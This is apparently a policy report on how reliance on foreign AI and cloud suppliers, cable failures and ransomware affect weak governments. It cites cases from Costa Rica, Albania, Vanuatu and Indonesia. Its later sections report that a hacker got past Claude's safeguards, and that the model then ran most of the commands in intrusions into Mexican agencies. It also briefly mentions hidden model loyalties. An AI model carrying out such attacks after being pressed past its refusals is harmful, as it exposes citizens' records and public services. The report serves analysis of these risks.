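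The controls also applied to US allies, including Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). In late June the US government restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI, another leading developer, kept a new model within the US, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

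Little stopped working during those 18 days. The models were only days old, Anthropic's other models stayed online, and Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most businesses had yet to build much on the new ones. The political effect was larger. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes the shutdown as the first real use of a "kill switch" that European officials had feared, and politicians quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* called access to such models critical infrastructure. An identical order against a model that ministries had relied on for two years could do much more damage. This order showed that cutting off access is technically easy, but not that it works as coercion, because the order didn't single out any government or demand anything from one.

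In the exposure formula, denial is rarely attempted but very likely to succeed technically, since the supplier only has to close an account. Nobody lost control of a country in these cases, but none of the targets was a weak government, and Nayara could sue in a country whose market mattered to its supplier. A government that ran its payroll, customs and identity checks through one foreign company might have no substitute ready and no court that the company had to obey.

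### Espionage

China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and Chinese companies built and equipped it. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed sources inside the organization, reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. The transfers reportedly lasted from the building's opening in January 2012 until January 2017, when technicians noticed that the network was busiest while the offices were empty. The African Union then bought its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them, according to the newspaper.

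China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, chair of the African Union Commission, said the allegations were false. Huawei, which had supplied equipment, also denied wrongdoing. Nobody has published the traffic records, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The African Union depends on Chinese money and has reasons to avoid accusing China, which makes its denial less persuasive, though anonymous officials can have motives too. In 2020 Reuters described an internal African Union memo about a different operation, in which suspected Chinese hackers had copied footage from the building's security cameras.

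No member government is known to have fallen because of the five years of spying alleged in the 2018 report. A government that loses its secrets usually keeps its authority, so the risk is more indirect. A supplier's home government could learn which ministers take bribes or which officers are unhappy, and tell the president or the president's enemies. It might also learn how little the country would accept in a negotiation.

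Western suppliers pose a similar problem because, under American law, courts can require a cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but ordinary cloud software usually has to decrypt the data to work on it. Encryption also doesn't help if the supplier closes the account.

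### Accidental failure

On 14 March 2024, four undersea cables (WACS, MainOne, ACE and SAT-3) broke near Côte d'Ivoire. MainOne's operator suspected movement of the seabed and ruled out ships' anchors because the cable lay about three kilometres down. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, put connectivity in Côte d'Ivoire that morning at about 4% of its usual level. Connectivity fell as low as 14% in Benin, 17% in Liberia and 25% in Ghana. The disruption reached about a dozen African countries and hit banks and telecoms companies. Operators restored much of the service within days by sending traffic through other cables, including Google's Equiano, but the repairs took weeks.

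Four cables sound like plenty of insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each is out of action on 2% of days. If they break independently, all four are out together on

$$0.02^4 = 0.00000016$$

of days, or about one day in 17,000 years. Now suppose that they cross the same unstable stretch of seabed, and that once every twenty years a landslide cuts all of them for thirty days. They are then out together on about 0.4% of days, which is more than 25,000 times as often. A fifth cable on the same route would hardly change that figure. One on a different route would help a great deal, as would a land connection to a neighbour with its own cables.

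No government lost its authority because of the March failure. Calls and data that stayed inside a country could often still get through, whereas in Sudan a month earlier armed men had shut down the domestic networks as well. Tonga had a more severe outage in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption cut its only international cable. The main island relied on limited satellite links for about five weeks until the cable was repaired, and the government stayed in charge throughout. The March failure and the Tonga outage suggest that poor countries can survive the loss of foreign connections when much of the state still works on paper and in person. They are weaker evidence about a country whose clerks need a foreign AI model to process every claim.

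### Influence without a threat

Dependence on foreign suppliers can affect a government even if it never loses a service. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues in its sixth chapter, *AI's Political Impact*, that asymmetric dependence can shape a country's choice of technology even if the stronger country never mentions the dependence.

Fear of losing an export market can decide which AI system a country buys. Suppose a minister values a Chinese system at 10 and an American one at 8. The country sells most of its exports to the United States, and losing that market would cost it 100. If the minister thinks that choosing the Chinese system adds even a 5% chance of losing the market, the expected cost is 5, which reduces the Chinese system's value to 5. The minister therefore buys the American one, although the United States has made no threat that anyone could report.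 A minister whose country owed China money would have a similar reason to choose the Chinese system.

The chapter draws a historical parallel with genetic modification. Countries with closer ties to the EU tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of modified organisms, earlier than countries closer to the United States. The chapter's AI example is Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains launched in 2025, whose signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade. This pattern suggests that dependence may influence which countries join, but allies also sign many agreements together because they share views, and the chapter acknowledges that some may have joined for investment. Few of the signatories are developing countries.

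The World Bank's chapter gives reasons to doubt that developing countries can gain much bargaining power from the minerals and data that AI companies need. Several of these countries mine essential minerals, but a mine gives a government little bargaining power if another country does the processing, and some deposits are not worth extracting. Their populations also produce large amounts of data, but a developer can usually do without any one country's share. Much of this data sits in unconnected government offices and informal systems, in dozens or hundreds of languages, many with too few speakers to justify a specialized model.

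This kind of influence reduces a country's independence, but it isn't destabilization as defined here. It may even help an incumbent who chooses the right patron. The danger arises when the patron changes its mind after the country has built its services on the chosen supplier.

### The price of AI sovereignty

Governments that dislike this dependence often promise "AI sovereignty". Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) uses the term for strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. In practice, it often means buying chips, building data centres, training a national model and requiring companies to keep data inside the country.

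The World Bank's chapter warns that this can become a development trap. A country that builds a data centre at home to gain independence still needs foreign chips and software, and if a foreign company runs it, that company's own government may be able to demand the data. Local opposition is also a political liability for a government that has promised a national data centre, because it can't move the project to another country as a private developer could. Residents of Johor, the Malaysian state with Southeast Asia's fastest-growing cluster of data centres, have objected to the rapid construction, and similar opposition has appeared in Brazil and Mexico.

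The trap is worse for small countries because much of the cost of a national AI system is fixed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a basic system costs $500 million a year whatever the size of the country. That is $5 per person in a country of 100 million, but $100 per person in a country of five million, which could be more than the government spends on each person's health care. According to the chapter, each country that leaves the shared market also leaves the remaining suppliers with fewer customers to spread their costs across, which raises prices for everyone. Large foreign firms can still sell chips and software to all the separate national projects.

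It proposes a middle path, in which a country accepts some dependence but reduces the worst of it. The country would buy from several suppliers within each layer, insist that their products work together, and use open-weight models where it can. It would also improve its rules on data, take part in setting technical standards, and bargain jointly with similar countries. The World Bank expects developing countries to gain more from adapting AI to local languages and institutions than from building their own all-purpose models.

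For most poor countries this is better advice than self-sufficiency, but it takes a lot of state capacity. The government has to write contracts that let it leave a supplier, test whether a second supplier's system works, and keep staff who understand both systems. Mixing American and Chinese products can also expose a country to conflicting rules, according to the chapter.

The large powers may not allow it either. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had drafted a letter telling countries they can't combine membership of Pax Silica with membership of conflicting initiatives. The letter, which The Jerusalem Post quotes, doesn't name China, but Beijing had launched its own AI organization in July, and Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and Pax Silica. Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026) puts the number of intended recipients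 at 35. The draft was undated and might have changed before anyone sent it. Whitehead's *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI Stacks* (2026) reports that the country's communications minister has said it won't align with either side. South Africa is the only African country with its own public-cloud AI hub, so it can probably refuse more easily than its neighbours.

### Is a foreign cloud safer than a local data centre?

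The risks of depending on a foreign company have to be weighed against those of the alternative, which may be a badly cooled room in a ministry basement with an unreliable generator and a few underpaid administrators. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America. In 2024 a ransomware attack crippled Indonesia's national data centre. Even rich states make mistakes in hosting their own data. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup.

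Averages favour the foreign cloud. Suppose a local data centre is down for ten days a year. A foreign one is down for one day, and there is also a 2% chance each year that its owner or its owner's government cuts the customer off for sixty days. The expected loss abroad is

$$1 + 0.02 \times 60 = 2.2 \text{ days a year}$$

which is less than a quarter of the loss at home. But the ten days at home probably come a few hours at a time, and officials learn to work around them. Sixty days in a row could mean two months without paying the army, and they would most likely come during a political crisis. A government worried about its survival might reasonably accept more small failures to avoid one long one.

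Ukraine is the best real test of relying on foreign cloud services. Its law had required the state to keep much of its data on servers inside the country. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law to let officials move data to foreign clouds. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to help carry the data out, and Microsoft provided cloud services for free. Microsoft later said that an early Russian missile strike had targeted a government data centre, and that Ukraine had moved many of its most important digital operations to the cloud within ten weeks. Both companies had an interest in publicizing the result, but the government did keep working, and Ukrainians kept access to public services that a few missiles might otherwise have ended.

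The move worked under unusually good conditions. Ukraine had skilled officials and well-organized digital records, its suppliers wanted to help, and the suppliers' governments supported it. A low-capacity state would probably struggle to find and copy its records in ten weeks, and Amazon might not send anyone to help. If the state's enemy were a US ally, its data might be less safe abroad than at home.

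Even Ukraine has experienced the risks of depending on foreign suppliers. In March 2025, during a dispute with President Zelensky, Washington suspended Ukrainian users' access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. It restored access within days, after talks between the two governments. The cloud services continued throughout. The episode suggests that a patron can withdraw help that the army uses without cutting off civilian records, but Washington decided which services to withdraw.

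### Copies abroad and models at home

A data embassy gives a government some of the safety of storing data abroad, with more legal control than an ordinary foreign cloud service offers. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement in 2017, with Luxembourg. It keeps copies of essential databases, such as its population and land registers, on its own servers in a Luxembourg data centre. Luxembourg grants the servers immunity similar to an embassy's, so its police can't search them without Estonia's permission. If an invader or a fire destroyed the originals, Estonia could keep working from the copies.

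Storing copies of state registers in a data embassy abroad protects better against a local disaster than against a dispute over who governs. Suppose officers overthrow an African president and demand the access codes to the country's data embassy, while the president demands them from exile. The host country would have to decide whom to recognize. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves, which kept the money from the Taliban but also from the Afghan economy. Access to registers stored abroad could be frozen in a similar way, leaving nobody able to issue a land title. A government would need to agree in advance who may open the copies if there are two claimants.

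A data embassy also depends on the cables that connect it to its home country and on staff who update the copies, so it makes more sense as a backup than for a ministry's daily work. Several poor countries could share the cost of a site, provided each kept its own encryption keys.

Open-weight models are a better remedy for losing access to AI, since an order like the June 2026 one couldn't switch off a copy running on a ministry's own machines. The surveillance platform in Mali already runs on local models. Saif Khan, a former US official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expects calls for sovereignty to push much of the world, at least at the margin, towards Chinese open-weight models rather than American frontier ones.

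Running such a model for a whole administration still takes chips, electricity and engineers. If the ministry rents the machines from a foreign cloud, it has only exchanged one supplier for another. But a modest model on a few local servers could keep the most urgent services going through a dispute, and the ministry could rent a better one the rest of the time. This backup fails if nobody has tested it before the account closes, or if the forms and software work only with the rented model. The ministry must also find and repair the local model's flaws itself, including any hidden loyalty of the kind that Lamerton and Roger showed is hard to detect.

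## Cyberattacks on governments with limited defences

Hackers can shut down a government's computers without owning the cloud service or cable it relies on. They need only one way in, and there are many in a ministry with old software and few specialists. In 2022 and 2024, hackers stopped much of the digital work of the governments of Costa Rica, Albania, Vanuatu and Indonesia. AI played no known part in these attacks, so they are evidence of how poorly defended governments coped before attackers had capable AI.

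### What national cyber defence consists of

Most of these attackers used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the victim can't open them without a key that the attackers sell. Attackers typically get into one computer with a stolen password or through a software flaw. They then spend days or weeks moving to other machines, copying files and looking for backups, before encrypting everything they can reach.

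Governments can interrupt an attack at several points. They need staff to install patches (software makers' fixes for known flaws), watch for intruders and cut off infected machines. A national response team passes warnings between ministries, helps those under attack and knows whom to call abroad. Backups let a ministry rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, if at least one copy is out of the attackers' reach. Laws let police pursue hackers and can oblige agencies to report breaches. All of this costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

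Patching alone won't keep attackers out of a large organization. Suppose a ministry has 300 computers, each with a 99% chance of being fully patched. The chance that at least one of them has a known flaw is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

A lot therefore depends on how soon staff notice an intruder and how much they can restore afterwards.

### What the Global Cybersecurity Index measures

The usual way to compare national defences is an index from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The latest edition, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries and has 83 questions, one of them unscored, under five headings: law, technical measures (such as a response team), organization (such as a national strategy), capacity development (training, public awareness and research) and cooperation. Governments answer yes, partly or no and send evidence, which ITU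 checks. Each heading is worth 20 points, and the total puts a country in one of five tiers, from Tier 1 (95 points or more) to Tier 5 (below 20). The next edition will probably appear in late 2027, according to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

The global average is 65.7. The median scores below come from the World Bank book *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024), and the figures on response teams come from ITU.

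| Income group | Median score | Countries with a national response team |
|---|---|---|
| High | 94 | 89% |
| Upper-middle | 66 | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 63 | 67% |
| Low | about 45 | 46% |

Regions differ as much as income groups. In Europe, 34 of 46 countries are in the top two tiers, compared with 9 of 44 in Africa and 6 of 35 in the Americas. The ITU groups most of North Africa with the Arab states.

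ITU acknowledges that its Global Cybersecurity Index records whether a measure exists, not how good it is. A country with full marks under four of the five headings and half marks for technical measures would still score 90 and land in Tier 2. Some placings seem inconsistent with how countries have fared against real attacks. Indonesia is in Tier 1, the highest, although a ransomware attack in the year of publication showed that its national data centre had hardly any backups. Ukraine is in the same tier as Vanuatu, Tier 3, although it has fought off Russian state hackers for a decade.

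The same publication's figures on practice are much worse. Only 0.43% of internet providers in Africa and 11.28% in Europe had adopted a standard safeguard against attackers who redirect people to fake websites. ITU counted 132 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, but only 64 had both a strategy with an action plan and a record of national security audits. The index therefore indicates reasonably well which governments have started building defences, but it is a poor guide to which could survive an attack.

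### Costa Rica in 2022

In mid-April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry. According to eDiscovery Today's *Costa Rica Reduced to Pen and Paper by Ransomware* (2022), an official told Jorge Mora, the country's digital governance chief, that staff had failed to contain the attack and had disconnected the entire ministry. The online tax system and the customs system went down, and traders had to clear imports and exports by hand. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* records that the ministry announced a change to the tax filing deadline on 19 April.

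In 2022, the ransomware gang Conti demanded $10 million from Costa Rica's government. President Carlos Alvarado said the state would pay nothing, as Paganini (2022) reported in *Conti ransomware claims responsibility for the attack on Costa Rica*. The gang had stolen 672 gigabytes of data from several institutions. It published almost 97% of that data, according to INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022).

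Alvarado's term ended on 8 May. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a state of emergency as soon as he took office (Córdoba, 2022, *Ransomware gang threatens to overthrow Costa Rica government*). It was the first national emergency that any government had declared over a cyberattack. A week later, Conti doubled its demand to $20 million and wrote that it was "determined to overthrow the government by means of cyberattack" (The Tico Times, 2022, *Conti Group threatens Costa Rican government once again*).

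Chaves responded that the country was at war. He also said that the gang had collaborators inside Costa Rica, and blamed Alvarado for not investing in cybersecurity. He said 27 institutions were affected. ClickOrlando's *Ransomware gang threatens to overthrow Costa Rica government* (2022) reports that these included municipalities and state-run utilities, though some later accounts describe all 27 as ministries. According to The Brazilian Report (2022), nine of the institutions were seriously affected and civil servants were paid late.

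Experts cited in NBC Washington's *Ransomware Gang Threatens to Overthrow Costa Rica Government* thought regime change highly unlikely and doubted it was the real goal. Conti had no known allies in Costa Rican politics and no one to replace Chaves. It was also in trouble. The US State Department had offered $10 million for information on its leaders, and the gang's public website and negotiation site shut down soon after the new demand, according to Today's General Counsel's *Ransomware Assault on Costa Rican Government* (2022).

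On 31 May a second attack took the public health service's systems offline, and hospitals had to work on paper and postpone appointments. This time the ransomware came from Hive, another Russian gang, which experts suspected of helping Conti rebrand and evade sanctions on ransom payments (Krebs on Security, 2022).

Spain, the United States, Israel and Microsoft all helped Costa Rica recover. The recovery was slow, partly because some public bodies ran outdated software and some had nobody working on cybersecurity, according to a specialist quoted by Q Costa Rica. The crisis is usually said to have lasted 56 days, from 17 April to 11 June, but the health service was still recovering at the end of that period.

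The government was never close to falling. Chaves could explain the damage by pointing out that the first attack had begun under his predecessor, and he served his full term.

### Albania, Vanuatu and Indonesia

Governments in three other countries have had comparable failures.

| | Albania, July 2022 | Vanuatu, November 2022 | Indonesia, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Iranian state hackers | An unidentified ransomware gang | Brain Cipher, a ransomware gang |
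| Services lost | Most online government services, including tax payments and civil registries | Nearly all government servers, affecting fire and rescue, tax and utility payments | Systems of more than 200 public bodies, including airport immigration |
| Time offline | Days for most services | About a month for many services | Days for immigration, weeks for some others |
| Backups | The prime minister said that no data was lost for good | The courts lost five months of data | None for about 98% of the data in the centre |
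| Political result | Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran, and the government stayed in office | The government stayed, and lost power ten months later over other disputes | A senior official resigned, and the presidency changed hands on schedule |

Albania was a political target because it shelters an Iranian opposition group. The hackers got in through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, though a patch had been available for two years. *The Impact of Corruption on Cybersecurity*, a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that understaffed teams had left the software unpatched, and that Albania has never explained why. Prosecutors later sought house arrest for five public IT officials. Vergara Cobos writes that the attack destroyed sensitive public data, which seems to contradict the prime minister. But both could be right if the hackers wiped some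 machines and technicians restored them from backups.

Attackers struck Vanuatu within days of a change of government, when new ministers hardly knew their staff. Officials resorted to typewriters and telephone books. DFRLab takes the attack on this country of about 320,000 people as proof that global gangs now target even the smallest states.

Indonesia had made backups optional, and many agencies had skipped them to save money, so the government had no way to recover much of the data without the gang's key. It refused to pay the $8 million ransom, but about two weeks later the gang apologized and released the key for free.

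### Why the weakness persists

DFRLab argues that corruption is one reason many governments don't patch their software or keep backups, even though they have known for years that they should. Few officials can tell genuine network software from a pirated copy, so a supplier can charge a ministry full price, install a pirated copy that costs almost nothing and share the difference with whoever approved the purchase. The pirated copy usually has no connection to the software's maker, so it doesn't receive patches automatically. When the maker announces a flaw and publishes the fix, hackers learn about the flaw while the ministry's copy still has it. Managers who have taken kickbacks may also prefer to pay a ransom quietly, since an investigation of the breach could uncover the fraud.

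Pakistan's tax authority is the study's main example. It spent $80 million from a World Bank loan upgrading a data centre in Karachi whose equipment was too old for its makers to support. In January 2020 an American official publicly accused the authority of running pirated software there. In August 2021 a gang, probably Russian, broke into the centre's 1,500-plus computers, reportedly through pirated and unsupported Microsoft software. The authority has never named the supplier or disclosed whether it paid a ransom. The authority already had money for the upgrade, so a bigger budget might not have helped.

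The wider evidence is weaker. An industry group estimated that 56% of software in use in the Middle East and Africa was unlicensed, but its members sell licences. DFRLab also defines the "Global South" as every country outside the 60 ranked least corrupt in an index of perceived corruption. Corruption is bound to be common in a group defined that way, so comparing the Global South with the North can't show that corruption matters more than poverty. The study cites better evidence from research on eleven African countries, which found that controlling corruption reduced piracy more than raising incomes or procurement budgets did. None of the 23 African and Asia-Pacific national cybersecurity strategies that DFRLab reviewed mentions corruption or pirated software.

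Ukraine is the study's example of reform. In 2014 more than 80% of the software on the country's networks was pirated or unsupported, according to officials. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and caused billions of dollars of damage. By 2019 Ukraine had moved the government's IT purchases to a public bidding site, ProZorro. Officials put the pirated or unsupported share at 20% in 2020. DFRLab credits the reform with helping the country limit the damage from the 2,194 cyberattacks it recorded in 2022.

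Honest procurement probably helped, but in those years Ukraine also had help from foreign governments and software companies, and had moved many of its records to cloud servers abroad. The improvement had limits. Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and the security company Mandiant found that they caused another power cut in October 2022. In November 2023 investigators accused two senior cybersecurity officials of hiding a software kickback by classifying the purchase as secret, and the next month hackers knocked out the country's largest mobile operator for days.

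Civil service pay is a separate problem, because a ministry that trains a good security analyst may soon lose them to a bank or a remote job with a foreign employer. In the long run, a team's size equals the number of people it hires each year divided by the share who leave each year. A response team that hires ten people a year and loses 10% of its staff will settle at 100 people. If half leave every year, it will settle at 20, most of them beginners. Donors usually pay for training, but training more people helps much less when so many leave. Vergara Cobos reports that civilian government agencies and developing countries are among those hit hardest by a worldwide shortage of specialists. The governments of Canada and the United States spend more than $30 per person on cybersecurity, while those of India and Mexico spend less than $1.

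Cybersecurity also competes with needs that voters can see. Luis Adrián Salazar, a former technology minister of Costa Rica, told a 2025 panel that developing countries are thinking about poverty and access to water (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies*, 2025). Another panellist, Ram Mohan, said that preparing for a crisis attracts less funding than responding to one. Costa Rica is an example, since the United States promised it $25 million for cyber defence in 2023, the year after the attacks.

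### How fast attacks are growing and what they cost

Most governments publish no reliable count of cyberattacks, so World Bank researchers count news reports of them. Vergara Cobos estimates that publicly disclosed incidents grew by an average of 21% a year worldwide between 2014 and 2023. Growth was fastest in upper-middle-income countries, at 37%, compared with 22% in high-income countries and 17% in lower-middle-income ones. Countries below the high-income level had about 30% of the incidents.

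*The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024) describes two databases of cyber incidents. One, from the University of Maryland, holds about 11,000 incidents that researchers found on specialist websites, mostly in English, and checked by hand. For the other, the World Bank team used AI to search about five million news reports in 98 languages and found some 27,000 incidents. Since the start of the pandemic, incidents have risen by 24% a year in the first database but by only 4% in the second. The first also has no incidents for about two-thirds of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where many low-capacity states are. Some of the apparent growth must be growth in reporting, though Vergara Cobos doubts that reporting explains all of it.

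To estimate the economic cost, the team compared each country with itself over time:

$$\ln(\text{GDP per head}_{it}) = \alpha + \beta \ln(\text{incidents}_{it}) + u_i + \theta_t + \Gamma Z_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $u_i$ stands for everything about country *i* that doesn't change, $\theta_t$ for anything that affected all countries in year *t*, and $Z_{it}$ for population, internet use and mobile subscriptions three years earlier. In developing countries, the coefficient $\beta$ was −0.0138, so a doubling of incidents was associated with about 1% lower GDP per head.

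That result is statistically significant in the Maryland data only when the comparison accounts for population and internet use, and it is not significant in the larger database. Vergara Cobos and colleagues say that it is a correlation and does not prove that incidents cause the loss. A war or a political crisis could easily shrink an economy and attract hackers in the same year.

The World Bank's best-known estimate is that a developing country could raise GDP per head by about 1.5% by cutting the number of major incidents it suffers in a decade from around 50 to around 7. Applying the coefficient above to that reduction gives about 2.7%, so the 1.5% presumably comes from a different version of the model. The same doubts apply to the 1.5% figure either way.

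The estimate for Costa Rica is much simpler. Researchers multiplied a loss of about $30 million a day by 56 days to get roughly $1.6 billion, or 2.4% of a year's GDP. (Halcyon's *conti attacks Ministerio de Hacienda* puts the loss at $38 million a day.) The calculation assumes that the last day cost as much as the first, although customs officers had had weeks to get used to paper forms. It also seems to treat delayed trade as lost trade, although a container that clears customs a week late still gets sold. Costa Rica's economy grew by more than 4% that year. The attack was expensive, but its true cost was probably well below 2.4% of GDP.

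### Why these governments survived

In the exposure formula, weak defences mainly raise the chance that an attack succeeds technically, and they also lengthen the recovery. But none of the four governments lost its authority. Hackers also got into government networks in Chile and Montenegro in 2022. Montenegro's government lost a confidence vote at about the same time, but the dispute was over an agreement with the Serbian Orthodox Church.

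Six cases are too few to show that the danger is negligible. Even if one in five breaches on this scale brought down a government, there would be about a one-in-four chance that all six governments survived ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). The reasons these governments survived are more informative than the number that did.

A ransomware gang has no soldiers, and it needs a functioning government to pay the ransom. Encrypting tax records doesn't give military officers a rival leader to support, as a broadcast from a captured television station might. Officials in all four countries kept obeying the same ministers, although they had to work with pens and typewriters. Governments can also easily blame a foreign attacker. Albania's prime minister could present the breach as Iranian aggression, and voters re-elected him in 2025.

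These cases were also fairly easy tests, because all six countries were at peace and none faced a serious coup threat at the time. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so late pay could upset teachers and clerks but couldn't cause a mutiny. In a country where the army is already restless, a two-month payroll outage could be far more dangerous, especially if plotters knew in advance when it would start, though no known case has tested this. Low-capacity states at war, such as Somalia or South Sudan, are missing from the list, perhaps because they have fewer systems to attack and fewer journalists to report a breach.

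### What shortened recovery

A failure could become more than an administrative problem if it lasts long enough. Backups made the biggest difference to how long the outages lasted. Albania restored most services within days, while Indonesia depended on its attackers changing their minds. A backup has to be offline or otherwise out of reach, because ransomware gangs look for connected copies and encrypt those too. Staff also have to practise restoring it, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

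The speed of recovery from a cyberattack depends partly on how many skilled people are available. If a ministry has to clean and restore 200 servers and its own staff can manage four a day, the work takes 50 days. If foreign specialists raise the rate to ten a day, it takes 20. Restoring the most important systems first also helps. If the payroll and customs systems run on 20 of those servers, the ministry's own staff could have them back in five days by starting there, even though the whole job would still take 50. This only works if someone has already listed which systems matter most and which servers they need.

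All the smaller countries received foreign help. American investigators and Microsoft worked in Albania, and Australia sent specialists to Vanuatu. But such help depends on having allies, and it is likely to arrive late unless it is arranged in advance. More than half of low-income countries have no national response team, which would give foreign experts people to call who know the local network. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat on the panel that Digital Watch covered, worried that talk about AI would distract from basics like these.

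Costa Rica kept essential work going on paper while its computer systems were down. Customs officers could clear goods by hand because people still knew the procedure and the law allowed it. A government that has gone fully digital may have lost both the paper forms and the staff who remember how to use them, so it would need to keep a manual procedure for its most urgent services and rehearse it periodically.

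## What AI adds to cyberattack, and who gets AI for defence

The attacks on Costa Rica, Albania, Vanuatu and Indonesia required skilled people to find a way in, move from machine to machine and work out which files mattered. AI can now do much of that work. Since late 2025, attackers have used it against government bodies in Mexico and North Africa, and these cases provide some direct evidence of what AI adds to a cyberattack.

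### Skilled labour, time and custom tools

Breaking into a large organization used to take specialists days or weeks and often required custom software. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models describes an activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. The company thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. One group used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

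Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only how people use its own models, so the cases can't show how common such attacks are. AI-run attacks also often fail. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude to attack 30 targets around the world and got into only a few.

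Cheaper attacks matter most to targets that hackers used to ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacker is choosing between a bank and a small ministry. The bank is hard to break into but pays well, while the ministry is easy and pays little:

| | Bank | Small ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 20% |
| Payoff if it works | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected payoff | $100,000 | $20,000 |
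| Expected profit if an attack costs $50,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Expected profit if AI cuts the cost to $5,000 | $95,000 | $15,000 |

The bank was already worth attacking and presumably has defences to match. The ministry becomes worth attacking only when the cost of an attack falls, so the number of attempts against it each year rises from roughly zero. This is one of the uneven effects that could make weak states relatively more exposed than before.

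Unusual systems may also lose some of the protection that obscurity gave them. Hackers used to need a long time to understand a tax system that a local contractor wrote twenty years ago, with notes in a language few of them read. Anthropic thinks AI has ended this protection for anything connected to the internet. It was never very reliable, since a ransomware gang attacked Vanuatu in 2022 with no known help from AI.

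### One hacker and nine Mexican agencies

One unidentified person carried out the best-documented AI-enabled attack on a government. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the attack from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, based on the full report by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. Gambit came across the hacker's conversations with Claude online. Its researchers don't think the hacker worked for a foreign government.

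Gambit's list of victims includes the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and the water utility in Monterrey. The usual count is nine victims, but ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* gives at least ten, including a financial institution. The hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' logins and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

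Claude ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers, faster than human defenders could respond, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. It also looked for weaknesses and wrote software to exploit them. It refused some requests and eventually complied with others. Gambit says the hacker also used an OpenAI model for advice and to analyse the stolen data, but OpenAI says its tools refused to help. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts involved.

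Weak security at the agencies made this much easier. Gambit found evidence that the hacker exploited at least 20 flaws, and ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* lists outdated security practices as a significant factor. Without AI, a skilled team could probably still have got into the same systems, but a lone hacker would have struggled to work through nine organizations in under two months.

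Some of the supposed victims dispute the story. The electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorized access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied that its systems had been breached and said that only federal networks were affected. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* treats the theft as real despite the denials, but it relies on the same reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

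Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and confirmed that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Its response makes it hard to doubt that the campaign happened, but doesn't show what the hacker took from each agency.

Mexico is a middle-income country with a large civil service, and the campaign never threatened its government's authority. The hacker copied files but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't shut anything down. By February 2026 Gambit still didn't know what, if anything, the hacker had done with the stolen identities.

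### A Russian group in North Africa

The second case involves a much more experienced attacker. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian espionage operation whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones.

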